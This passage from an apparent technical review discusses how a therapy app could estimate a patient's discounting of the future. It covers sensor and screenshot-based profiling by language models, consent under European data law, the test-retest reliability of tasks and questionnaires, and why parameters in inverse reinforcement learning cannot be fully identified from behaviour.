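Sensor data may be more useful for following changes in one person than for ranking different people. Luken and colleagues, who developed the slider questions, suggest that discounting may vary with time and place and that continuous measurement could help an app adapt. To do this, the app has to compare a patient's bad nights with the same patient's good nights, because poor sleepers may differ from good sleepers in many other ways. *Sleep and smartphone use* (2026) separates comparisons within a person from comparisons between people, and its strong results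 between people suggest that habits matter.

Evidence that temporary conditions such as hunger and stress change discounting is mixed. For sleep, *Naps Do Not Change Delay Discounting Behavior in Young Adults* found that a nap made no difference to participants' choices between money now and $50 after two to 22 weeks. Participants made these choices before and after either a nap or a period awake, while a wrist monitor checked their sleep. A nap is a mild change, though, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from several bad nights in a row.

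An app would struggle to detect even a fairly large effect in one patient. Suppose poor sleep raises ln k by 0.5, which makes k about 65% higher, and daily measurements of ln k vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the app would need about 16 measurements after good nights and 16 after bad ones. That is about 32 nights, and a four-week programme has only 28. If the effect were 0.2, the app would need nearly 100 measurements of each kind.

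It may be more practical to add sleep to the state and leave k unchanged. Suppose a patient exercises on 80% of days after a good night and 40% after a bad one, and half of their nights are bad. Without sleep data, the app records exercise on 60% of days and treats the variation as choice noise. With sleep data, it can fit a higher burden after bad nights, or at least avoid recommending the hardest routine then. This can improve the app's forecast even if the data don't show why the burden seems higher, which might be because the patient is tired, in pain or short of time.

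### Language models that read the screen

Step counts and unlock times are easy to collect but reveal little about why a person acts as they do. Screenshots reveal much more, and language models can now turn them into written descriptions of what the person is doing. Three papers from 2026 use language models to build a profile of the user from everyday records, although one does not use screenshots.

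In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer people's motivations from screenshots of their computer use. A language model describes each action in words. A second model then groups the day's descriptions, looking for recurring patterns and contradictions, and proposes a motive for each group. One description can support several motives. The model repeats the process across days, which helps it separate lasting motives from short-lived ones. For one participant, it inferred that using productivity tools signalled an intention to work, but that the participant often turned to them only after tasks had piled up.

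Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves, giving 174 ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the accuracy of the inferred motives at 1.30 on average and that of simpler factual statements from an earlier system at 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the motives much higher than the factual statements for revealing something important about them (1.17 against −0.37). In a separate test, 12 people rated the actions proposed by an assistant that used the inferred motives as better suited to their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7), but no more immediately useful.

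These ratings are encouraging, but people may accept a description that would fit almost anyone. A harder test would mix in statements written about other participants and check whether people can pick out their own. The system also made mistakes that would matter in therapy. It treated one man's evenings cooking with friends as a problem for his research, which he disputed, and it misjudged a student because it had observed her only during spring break. A therapy app that started collecting data during a stressful week could misjudge a patient in the same way.

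Coco, the assistant in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), makes more limited inferences. Every few seconds, it examines recent screenshots, describes what the user seems to be trying to do and decides whether to offer help. It learns from whether the user accepts or dismisses its offers, and from signs that it missed a chance to help, such as the user repeating the same operation.

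Ten people used Coco for a week, and its F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 combines how often Coco's offers were welcome with how often it offered help when users wanted it, and a perfect score is 1. On the first day, six of the ten users received no helpful suggestions. The final score may be somewhat too high because the study counted a missed opportunity only when someone asked for help, and people who wanted help may not have asked.

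Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, consider what an assistant can learn in principle. Let S be the user's current situation, H everything the assistant has recorded and A its action. Then

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A better model can make fuller use of the records, but it cannot recover facts about this user that the records don't contain. If nothing on a patient's screen reflects how much the knee hurts, even an excellent language model can't work out the burden of a session from screenshots.

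Their prototype relies on written logs and a calendar and does not capture screens. One of the researchers used it for six months. When corrected, it revised its plans, for example by adding a recurring expense it had missed. The researcher wrote 24 daily logs in January, 9 in February and 31 in May. Because there was only one user, who also helped write the paper, this is a demonstration and not a test of accuracy. It does show that manual records can be patchy even when the person keeping them is committed to the project.

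None of the three systems estimates the user's discount factor, reward values, burden or transition beliefs. The γ in the formula in Shao and colleagues' paper discounts the feedback that the assistant receives and is unrelated to the user's patience. An app also can't simply convert a sentence such as "Avoids exercise when deadlines approach" into a parameter, because the avoidance might reflect a higher burden, a more tempting alternative or a belief that a rushed session won't help. The app could instead treat the sentence as a hypothesis and test it by adding deadlines to the state, fitting the exercise log with and without them, and keeping the change only if it improves predictions for days left out of the fitting.

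### Permission to collect and permission to infer

Someone who shares their sleep data may not realise that an app could use it to infer a health condition. Talebirad and colleagues therefore distinguish permission to collect a signal from permission to draw a particular conclusion from it. They argue that conclusions need the same protection as the raw data, and that when a user withdraws access, this should also apply to summaries, backups and synchronised copies. Under this distinction, a patient who agrees to share step counts with the therapy app would have to agree separately to let it label them as impatient.

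European data-protection law covers inferences about a person, such as how patient they are, as well as the sensor data behind them, such as step counts. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2016, defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's health, preferences or behaviour. An organisation needs a legal basis for profiling and must tell people what it uses their data for. Health data has stronger protection, and an organisation may process it only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent for a specified purpose. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. They can also ask to see the data held about them and have errors corrected. Decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects face further restrictions, which could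 matter if an insurer used a patient's estimated patience to set a premium.

Coco's screenshots stay on the user's device, and during the study the researchers collected only counts of how often users accepted, rejected and requested help. Shao and colleagues also recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what the assistant has learned. Wen and colleagues chose not to collect location or movement data, partly for privacy, although they thought it might have improved their predictions.

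The European regulation also limits collection to what is necessary for the stated purpose. Step counts easily meet that requirement if the prescribed exercise is walking, because they record the behaviour the app is meant to support. Screen time is much harder to justify as a measure of patience, because a single question about money is likely to reveal more and the patient can see what they are being asked.

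## How stable the measured values are and whether they predict daily behaviour

Measured patience is fairly stable by the standards of psychological tasks, but it predicts everyday behaviour only weakly. A therapy app that measures a patient's patience in the first week can sensibly rely on the result for the rest of the programme only if the patient would get about the same result a few weeks later and the result is related to whether they exercise.

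### How far to trust one score

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Researchers often report a close relative, the intraclass correlation (ICC), which Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write as

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

The variance between sessions covers changes that everyone shares, such as getting faster with practice, and the error variance covers changes that differ from person to person. An ICC of 1 means everyone keeps the same score, and an ICC of 0 means the scores can't be used to tell people apart. By a common convention, 0.4 is moderate, 0.6 is good and 0.8 is excellent.

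The ICC describes a group, so for a single patient the standard error of measurement (SEM) is more useful. It gives the typical size of the error in one score, in the score's own units. If the group's average stays the same between sessions,

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

where SD is the standard deviation of people's scores. Suppose ln k has a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the screen-time example, and a task gives one patient a half-life (another name for the ED50) of 30 days.

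| Reliability | SEM of ln k | 95% range for the patient's half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 4 to 240 days |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 8 to 112 days |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 16 to 58 days |

Ahn and colleagues' adaptive money task had a reliability of about 0.8 over a month. That is excellent by convention, but the half-life is still uncertain by a factor of nearly four in either direction.

### Why a dependable experiment can rank people badly

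In the flanker task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points, and they respond more slowly when the arrows around it point the other way. Psychologists regard tasks like this as dependable because the slowdown appears in nearly every experiment. Hedge and colleagues gave seven such tasks to groups of 40 to 60 students twice, three weeks apart.

In their first group, the flanker slowdown had an ICC of 0.40 and an SEM of 15 milliseconds. The students' reaction time when all the arrows agreed had a larger SEM, 24 milliseconds, but a higher ICC, 0.74. If changes between sessions are small enough to ignore, these figures imply that the students' true slowdowns had a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds and their true reaction times one of about 40. The task measures the slowdown more precisely, but people differ so little in it that even a small error can change their ranking.

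This is called the reliability paradox. Differences between people make an average effect harder to detect, so experimenters tend to keep using tasks on which people differ little. In an extreme case, another group of students was clearly faster on average, in both sessions, at recognising a large letter than the small letters that formed it, but the ICC of this effect was 0. The same students also filled in an impulsivity questionnaire designed to tell people apart, and the ICCs of its five scales ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

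The paradox could also affect an experiment with reminders in a therapy app. Suppose a reminder adds 10 minutes of exercise a week on average, the true gain varies between patients with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the app measures each patient's gain with an error of 5 minutes. In a trial with 100 patients, the average gain would be nearly 19 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the reminder works. But the reliability of the individual gains would be only 4 / (4 + 25), or 0.14, too low to identify who benefits most. This low reliability does little harm if the average is a good estimate for nearly everyone, but it would matter if the app needed to find the few patients whom a reminder doesn't help.

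Low reliability also makes groups look more alike than they are, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out. If two groups of patients truly differ by half a standard deviation, a task with a reliability of 0.5 shows a difference of only about 0.35 standard deviations.

### Tasks and questionnaires

Several large projects have compared tasks with questionnaires directly. *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports data from 150 people who completed 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires twice, an average of 115 days apart. The measures covered self-control, impulsivity, discounting and related abilities. The questionnaires were more reliable than the tasks in both the new data and the earlier studies the team reviewed.

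*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019) reports an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.80 for the questionnaires and 0.45 for the tasks. These figures are for the average of two sessions. For a single session, which is usually all an app has, the equivalents are about 0.67 and 0.29. Reliability varied a great deal between tasks, and discounting was among the more reliable.

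In the full sample of 522 people, tasks and questionnaires also hardly correlated with each other, even when both were supposed to measure the same trait. Someone who calls themselves impulsive may not behave impulsively in a task. The discounting measures correlated with one another but formed a group separate from all the other tasks.

The same split appears in research on risk preference, which matters to a therapy app because exercise may not work. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of how willing they said they were to take risks, how often they reported doing risky things, and how they behaved in tasks such as choosing between lotteries. People's stated willingness correlated only weakly with their behaviour in the tasks. But the measures of stated willingness shared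 a general factor (a score that summarises what several measures have in common), and this factor was also present in how often people reported taking real risks.

The general factor was very stable. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a reliability of 0.85 over six months among 109 of the participants, higher than for the tasks. It also reports that the factor captured 61% of the explained variance. The factor's share of the total variance is smaller, because the 61% excludes variation that the statistical model could not explain.

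Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled data on 358 risk measures from 579,114 people in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They separated random error from gradual change, and found an average reliability of 0.61 for stated willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reported frequency of risky behaviour and only 0.25 for tasks. The self-reports were more reliable even though most consisted of a single question, while the tasks took many choices. Reliability varied most for reports of behaviour, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

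Bagaïni and colleagues also found that different measures of risk preference agreed poorly, and they doubt that it is one coherent trait. This may be compatible with Frey's general factor, which comes from self-reports, because much of the disagreement is between self-reports and tasks.

A therapy app can't simply replace its tasks with questionnaires, because a questionnaire answer isn't a discount rate. Someone who rates "I act on impulse" 4 out of 5 may give the same answer again later, but the app would need other evidence to convert that answer into a rate. A task produces a number that the decision model can use directly, though it may be less stable.

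### Parameters that change from week to week

Parameters estimated by fitting a computational model to people's choices can also be unstable. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found poor to moderate reliability for parameters from two learning tasks, including a two-armed bandit, but high reliability for measures of personality and cognitive ability in the same people. In simulations, the procedure could detect good reliability if people stayed the same, so the researchers concluded that the participants' learning had changed between sessions. A single measurement of a patient's learning rate would therefore be a weak basis for an app to predict how quickly they will lose their pessimism about exercise.

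Schurr and colleagues followed such changes for 12 weeks in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (2024). Each week, participants did seven tasks and reported their mood, habits and activities. The tasks included a two-armed bandit, choices between sooner and later rewards, and choices between lottery tickets, according to the review *Increasing the Construct Validity of Computational Phenotypes of Mental Illness*, which describes the reliability of the parameters as mixed. Many parameters changed with practice and with how people felt. Some of what looks like measurement error may therefore be real change that other studies didn't record.

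With only two sessions, researchers can't tell real change from error. Jaffré and colleagues say this applies to their own measures of effort and reward, since a volunteer may have been more tired on the second visit. They also found that the least stable parameters were the ones their model recovered poorly in simulations, which suggests that error explains at least part of the instability.

The distinction affects how an app should collect data. Suppose lasting differences between patients account for 60% of the variance in measured ln k, day-to-day changes for 25% and errors in answering for 15%.

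| What the app does | Reliability as a measure of the lasting value |
|---|---|
| Asks a few questions on one day | 60 / (60 + 25 + 15) = 0.60 |
| Asks unlimited questions on one day | 60 / (60 + 25) = 0.71 |
| Asks a few questions on each of five days | 60 / (60 + 40/5) = 0.88 |

Extra questions on the same day reduce the errors in answering but do not reduce the effect of that day on the answers. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* supports this with data from more than 250 people who did tasks over several days. Reliability rose with the number of trials, but some traits may need more than one session. The calculation assumes that each day's change is independent of the next day's, so five measurements in a single bad week would help less than calculated.

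If the app is meant to estimate how patient someone is today, it should keep updating its estimate instead of averaging out day-to-day changes, because those changes are part of what it measures.

### Money, chocolate and an empty stomach

Hunger is one of the conditions that can change a measured discount rate within a day. In *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (Skrynka and Vincent, 2019), 50 people visited a laboratory twice, about nine days apart. In random order, they came once when they had eaten in the previous two hours and once after a ten-hour fast. On each visit, an adaptive task measured how they discounted hypothetical chocolate bars, money and music downloads.

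| Reward | Median half-life after eating | Median half-life after fasting | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate bars | 35 days | 3 days | 1.30 |
| Money | 90 days | 40 days | 0.63 |
| Music downloads | 40 days | 12 days | 0.62 |

Hunger made people less patient about food by far the most, but also about music, which can't relieve hunger. Skrynka and Vincent estimate that the effect on money and music was about 25% of the effect on food, measured by the average change in ln k. The medians in the table give a figure closer to 40%, so the exact share is uncertain. The participants also knew when they had fasted, and some may have answered as they thought a hungry person should.

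The change for money is larger than ordinary measurement error. A fall in half-life from 90 to 40 days raises ln k by 0.81, while the SEM of a task with a reliability of 0.8 was 0.67 in the earlier example. If an app asked a patient about money before breakfast one week and after lunch the next, the effect of eating might look like a lasting fall in discounting. Asking at the same time of day, after a meal, would avoid this.

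The table also shows that a person's discount rate depends on the reward. After eating, the typical participant's half-life was more than twice as long for money as for chocolate. Skrynka and Vincent cite earlier work in which people's discount rates for food, money, music, films and books were positively correlated. Someone who is impatient about money is therefore probably more impatient than average about recovery too, but an app can't work out that person's rate for recovery from the correlation alone. They also cite an experiment in which lack of sleep increased the discounting of effort but not of money. If exercise works the same way, an app that tested a tired patient with money questions would miss the most important change, the increased discounting of effort.

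Evidence on stress is weaker. King and colleagues asked 222 Americans from higher-income households how stressed they had felt over the past month. After adjustment for age, education, gender and income, people with stress one standard deviation above average had a k for $100 that was about 40% higher, though this link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. There was no clear link for $10,000. The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether stress makes people impatient.

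Experiments are better at establishing causes, and King and colleagues note that those on short-lived stress, such as having to speak in public, have found no reliable effect on discounting. They suggest that months of stress may act differently, but for now an app has little reason to change its estimate of a patient's discount rate because of one stressful day.

### Does measured patience predict what people do?

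Measurement error weakens any correlation between a parameter and behaviour. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula gives the size of the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the behaviour record)

Suppose patience and exercise have a true correlation of 0.4, and the discounting task and the exercise record have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. The observed correlation is 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.30, so patience appears to explain 9% of the variance in exercise instead of 16%.

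Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates the true correlation. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between two measures of how well people can stop themselves from pressing a key, and the correction raised it to 0.90. They present corrected figures only as illustrations, because the correction depends on uncertain reliabilities.

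The best available summary for physical activity is Tan and colleagues' average correlation of −0.155 with impatience. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the true correlation would be about −0.21. Patience would then explain only about 4% of the variance in physical activity, and measurement error might hide nearly half of that. General activity also differs from prescribed exercises, which may hurt and which promise a specific benefit.

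King and colleagues list failure to follow preventive care and treatment among the behaviours associated with steep discounting, but they don't say how strong the association is. Evidence on other health behaviour is patchy. Felton and colleagues mention links between steep discounting and obesity, substance use and gambling in adults. Some researchers describe these links as small.

The form of the question can also affect whether measured discounting predicts behaviour. In Luken and colleagues' study, people who discounted steeply when setting how long they would wait reported recent tobacco use more often in phone surveys over the next few days. Their answers about how much money they would accept showed no clear link with tobacco use. An app that used only the money questions might have missed the link between discounting and tobacco use.

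In a broader test, Eisenberg and colleagues used the tasks and questionnaires to predict eight outcomes, including smoking, binge drinking, obesity, mental health and income. Among people whose data the team had not used to fit the model, the questionnaires explained 10% of the variance on average and the tasks 1%, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.32 and 0.10. For a bell-shaped outcome, predictions with those correlations would place about 60% of people on the correct side of the median using the questionnaires and 53% using the tasks.

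The questionnaires may have had an unfair advantage because people also reported the outcomes themselves. Eisenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who describes themselves as impulsive because they drink heavily. Their answers then predict drinking partly because they already contain information about it. An app could get this kind of information more directly by asking how often the patient has exercised before, or by using its own log.

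### How far precision helps

Supporters of tasks can reply that the older ones were too noisy, and that better designs will reveal stronger links. Newer designs, such as the adaptive money questions, have reduced the noise. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* changed the flanker task and a combination of two similar tasks so that people had to process the conflicting information more fully, and obtained reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials per task.

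Hierarchical models are another way to reduce error. They estimate all patients together and pull each uncertain estimate towards the group's average. In the simplest case,

adjusted estimate = reliability × patient's own score + (1 − reliability) × group average

If the group's average ln k is −4, a patient scores −2 and the reliability is 0.5, adjusting the score toward the average gives −3. This lowers k from 0.14 to 0.05. The adjustment makes estimates more accurate on average, because extreme scores are partly luck. But if everyone has answered the same questions equally reliably, it moves all scores toward the average by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their order and can't improve their correlation with exercise. It helps more when some patients have answered many questions and others only a few.

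The results of Eisenberg and colleagues show the limits of this reply. They combined 129 noisy task scores into five factor scores, one of which measured only discounting. The factor scores were highly reliable when 150 people repeated the tasks, but they still explained only 1% of the variance in the outcomes. The researchers suggest that the tasks may measure abilities that matter for other outcomes but not for these, or that controlled tasks may have too little in common with ordinary life. They also leave open that a trait might predict behaviour better once the analyst takes the person's circumstances into account.

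A longer version of the attenuation formula separates precision from relevance. If the task is related to behaviour only through the quantity at work in daily life, then

observed correlation = √(task reliability) × c × b × √(reliability of the behaviour record)

where c is the correlation between what the task measures and the quantity at work in daily life, and b is the correlation between that quantity and behaviour. Suppose b is 0.5 and the exercise record has a reliability of 0.7.

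| Measure | Reliability | c | Correlation with exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough money task | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Precise money task | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Rough question about the therapy itself | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Nobody has measured c for physical therapy, so these values are illustrative. With them, nearly doubling the money task's reliability helps much less than asking about something closer to the patient's decision, such as whether they would give up half an hour this evening to sleep without pain two weeks sooner. The answer would depend on burden and the value of recovery as well as patience, so it would be less suitable for estimating γ but might predict exercise better.

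The running example gives another reason to doubt that money questions measure the relevant kind of patience. With the other values at their defaults, the patient two steps from recovery quits only if γ is below 0.29, which means that a reward loses more than 71% of its value in a day. In the fasting experiment, by contrast, the median hungry participant discounted money by about 2% over the first day and chocolate by 25%. The highest k that the 27-question Monetary Choice Questionnaire can give, 0.25 per day, is a loss of 20% over the first day.

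An app that used any of these rates in its model would predict that the patient keeps exercising. If the patient quits anyway, a more precise money task would only add certainty to the wrong prediction. The patient may discount the future far more steeply for exercise than for money, or may discount it at a normal rate but find the sessions more painful than the app estimated.

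## Why different parameters can produce the same behaviour, and how to tell them apart

A therapy app can't determine from skipped exercises alone whether a patient is impatient, doubts that the exercises work or has little interest in recovering. For example, three users may each be two sessions from recovery, with a burden of 1 per session. User A is impatient (low γ), B doubts that the sessions work (low p), and C attaches little value to recovery (low G). A user who is two sessions away exercises if γp²G exceeds 1 − γ + 2γp, and a user who is one session away exercises if pG exceeds 1.

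| User | γ | p | G | γp²G | 1 − γ + 2γp | Two steps away | pG | One step away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.36 | 1.02 | Skips | 6.0 | Exercises |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.64 | Skips | 2.0 | Exercises |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.65 | 1.12 | Skips | 1.8 | Exercises |

The three behave identically but need different help. Raising A's γ to 0.6 gives the default patient of the running example, who exercises from the start. No increase in γ does the same for B or C. Rearranging the two-step condition shows why:

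γ > 1 / (1 + p(pG − 2))

The right-hand side is below 1 only if pG is above 2. Two successes take 2/p sessions on average, so recovery must be worth more than the total burden of those sessions. For B the value of recovery equals the burden, and for C it is smaller, so even a perfectly patient person in either position would have no reason to start.

| User | Starts exercising if γ alone rises above | If p alone rises above | If G alone rises above |
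|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | never | 28 |
| B | never | 0.38 | 27 |
| C | never | 0.91 | 5.2 |

Evidence that the exercises work could be enough to get B to do them, but it wouldn't change A's behaviour, because A would skip them even if certain of success.

Choice noise makes the three records differ slightly. With τ = 1, A exercises on 33% of days two steps away, B on 32% and C on 35%, and an app would need well over a thousand days to tell B from C reliably. One step away, the rates differ more, at 99%, 68% and 60%, because postponing recovery by a day reduces its value to A by 90%. The app can use those differences only if it already knows the burden, which it usually has to estimate too.

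### Two percentages and four unknowns

Parameters are identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single out one set of values. For the exercise log, suppose we have the exact frequency with which a user exercises in each state. With all values in units of τ, the softmax rule makes L, the natural logarithm of the odds of exercising, equal to Q(exercise) − Q(skip). This difference is all the app can learn from the log about each state. Each action value combines today's reward with a discounted future, so the app has to work out how much of the difference comes from each.

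Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out a way to do this when the reward for one action is known. In the example that action is skipping, which earns 0 and leaves the user where they were. Let m be −ln P(skip), which the app can calculate from the log. The softmax rule makes the value of a state V = Q(skip) + m, and Q(skip) is γV, so V = m/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the value of exercising, with b for the burden, gives one equation for each state:

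L₂ = −b + k(m₁ − m₂)

L₁ = −b + pG − k × m₁

where k = pγ/(1 − γ) and the subscripts count the steps to recovery. The app observes two percentages and has four unknowns: γ, p, b and G. It can choose any γ and p it likes and solve for the other two. The table does this for B's record of 32% two steps away and 68% one step away.

| Assumed γ | Assumed p | Implied burden | Implied worth of recovery |
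|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 10.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.43 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.7 |

Each row reproduces the record perfectly. The first row is close to B's real values, differing slightly because these equations also treat the user's future choices as noisy. The second row describes a confident person who finds the sessions unpleasant, and the third describes an impatient person who doesn't much want to recover.

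A longer programme supplies more percentages, but they still don't identify γ, p and G separately. For every step before the last, the equation has the same form as the one for L₂, so γ and p enter only through k and pG. A patient with γ = 0.6, p = 0.6 and G = 10 therefore behaves the same as one with γ = 0.82, p = 0.2 and G = 30, however many sessions the programme requires. The second patient expects slower progress but is more willing to wait for it.

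Decision models in general have the same problem. With S states and A actions, behaviour supplies S × (A − 1) independent probabilities, but the rewards alone are S × A unknowns. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) restates Magnac and Thesmar's theorem that, once the analyst has set the reward of one reference action, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 has a set of rewards that fits the data perfectly. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the chosen discount factor. Economists often assume a plausible value such as 0.95, which might suit a firm's yearly decisions but is hard to defend for a person deciding each day whether to do something painful.

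### Rewards that cancel out

Even when γ and p are known, an app can't recover the rewards without further assumptions, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two patients both have γ = 0.6 and a burden of 1. The first values recovery at 10 and cares about nothing else along the way. The second gets a thrill worth 3 on reaching the halfway point, feels frustration worth −2 on each later day they stay there, and values recovery at 5.

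These two patients make the same choices. If the second patient recovers the day after reaching halfway, their reward is 5 less than the first patient's. After one day's discount, that difference is 3, which exactly offsets the thrill. If they are stuck for a day first, the frustration subtracts 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the smaller reward subtracts 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which again adds up to 3.

Computer scientists call this reward shaping. Attach any number Φ to each state, and add Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, Φ is −5 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole sequence of states, the additions come to

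Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + … = Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the number for the starting state, which no action can change. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state and doesn't change the choice probabilities. Kang also gives the converse, which Magnac and Thesmar proved. If γ and the transitions are known, two reward functions produce the same softmax behaviour only if they differ by shaping.

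If a stressful month lowers both patients' discount factors to 0.2, the first patient gives up two steps away, while the second keeps exercising for the thrill of getting halfway. An app that had fitted either patient's record perfectly could still mispredict how that patient would respond to such a change.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends this result to hyperbolic discounters. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring rewards, and sometimes other parameters, from observed actions. Skalse and Abate first had to decide what a person does when their preferences reverse. In their example, joining a gym has a value of −1, working out a day later has a value of −16, and the benefit a day after that has a value of 30, all before discounting with k = 1. Before the person joins, the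 whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once they are at the gym, working out is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A "resolute" person joins and works out anyway, a "naïve" one joins but then goes home, and a "sophisticated" one foresees the reversal and never joins.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three types, a person's behaviour doesn't pin down their rewards well enough to predict what they would do under a different discount function. The result holds in almost any problem that ends within a fixed number of steps, unless the two functions discount the first step equally. So an app can't watch a patient who discounts hyperbolically, infer their rewards and then reliably calculate what they would choose if they were more patient. However, the proof allows any reward function. A model with just a burden and a value for recovery rules out most of the alternatives, including the thrill at the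 halfway point, and will be wrong about patients who do feel that thrill.

### Behaviour maps

Ankile and colleagues use a chart called a behaviour map to show, before collecting any data, how much a person's behaviour would reveal about γ and p. They fix the states, actions and rewards, then solve the decision problem for every combination of γ and p. The chart has γ on one axis and p on the other, and they colour each point by the resulting behaviour. Equivalent policies get the same colour, so skipping every Monday counts as the same behaviour as skipping every Tuesday.

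The map for the therapy example, with G = 10 and no choice noise, has three regions. Anyone with p at or below 0.1 never exercises. For everyone else, the boundary between starting straight away and exercising only when one step from recovery runs as follows:

| Believed chance of success p | Exercises from the start if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | never |
| 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
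| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 |

Users A and B are both in the region between "never exercises" and "exercises from the start", which covers about 41% of the map. Seeing someone behave like them rules out the other 59% of combinations but doesn't show where in the region the person is. The map assumes that recovery is worth 10, so C isn't on it. Nofshin illustrates the problem with a confusion like the one between A and C, where a short-sighted person and one who sees little reward in the goal both avoid it.

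Ankile and colleagues argue that an assistant can use a map even when it can't identify the user's parameters. If the app could raise both γ and p by 0.2, A would move to γ = 0.3 and p = 0.8, B would move to γ = 0.8 and p = 0.4, and both would start exercising. C would too, though only just. An app with a programme that improves both parameters might not need to know which of the three users it had.

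Solving a realistic therapy problem for every combination of parameters can take a lot of computing, so it helps to find a simpler problem whose map of behaviour across those combinations has the same shape. In the problems studied, counting how often the behaviour changes along each edge of the map was enough to tell whether two maps matched. Two applications can match even if a "low" discount factor γ means below 0.3 in one and below 0.2 in the other. A designer could then transfer the advice to work on patience first from the simpler problem to the real one, but would still have to find the real threshold for γ.

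### Whether simplicity can decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't work for inferring preferences. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns rewards into actions and includes any irrationality in how the person does so.

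If we reverse the signs of all the rewards in any explanation of user C, C now hates recovery and enjoys the burden. The predicted behaviour stays the same if the planner also changes from favouring the best action to favouring the worst. Another explanation sets every reward to 0 and has a planner that ignores rewards and carries out C's policy. A third has a perfectly rational planner and a reward of 1 for doing whatever C does.

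Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies an explanation. Reversing the signs takes only a few extra lines. The other two explanations need C's policy, but any explanation that fits can generate that policy, so they too are at most slightly longer than the simplest one. A true account of what a person wants and how they fall short is probably much longer. Choosing the shortest program therefore doesn't guarantee finding the person's real preferences, and the analyst has to add assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour, for example that people mostly don't seek what they hate.

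Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would also count against using simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. Physicists split their observations into laws of nature and starting conditions, and similar tricks could produce short but absurd splits there too. The same year, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They still had to assume either that the rewards were known in some tasks or that people were close to rational, which tends to support Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion.

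A therapy app can reasonably dismiss the possibility that a patient hates recovery, because patients can say what they want and most people who start physical therapy want to recover. But this doesn't distinguish A, B and C, because all three want to recover and use the same planner, and their explanations are equally simple.

### Known rewards

The most direct remedy is to know some of the rewards already. An anchor is an action whose reward the analyst knows in every state. Kang's example comes from a study of bus maintenance, in which a manager decides each month whether to replace an engine, and the cost of a new engine is on record. If γ and the transitions are also known, the choice probabilities determine all the other rewards.

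Skipping is the anchor in the therapy example, but its reward of 0 is only an assumption, because nobody has independently measured what an evening without exercises is worth. Even with this anchor, the implied value of recovery in the table for user B ranged from 2.7 to 10.4, depending on the assumed γ and p.

### Changes that affect only the future

To estimate γ, economists look for something that changes a person's future without changing today's reward. If the person then behaves differently, it must be because they care about the future. Economists call the assumption that today's reward stays the same an exclusion restriction.

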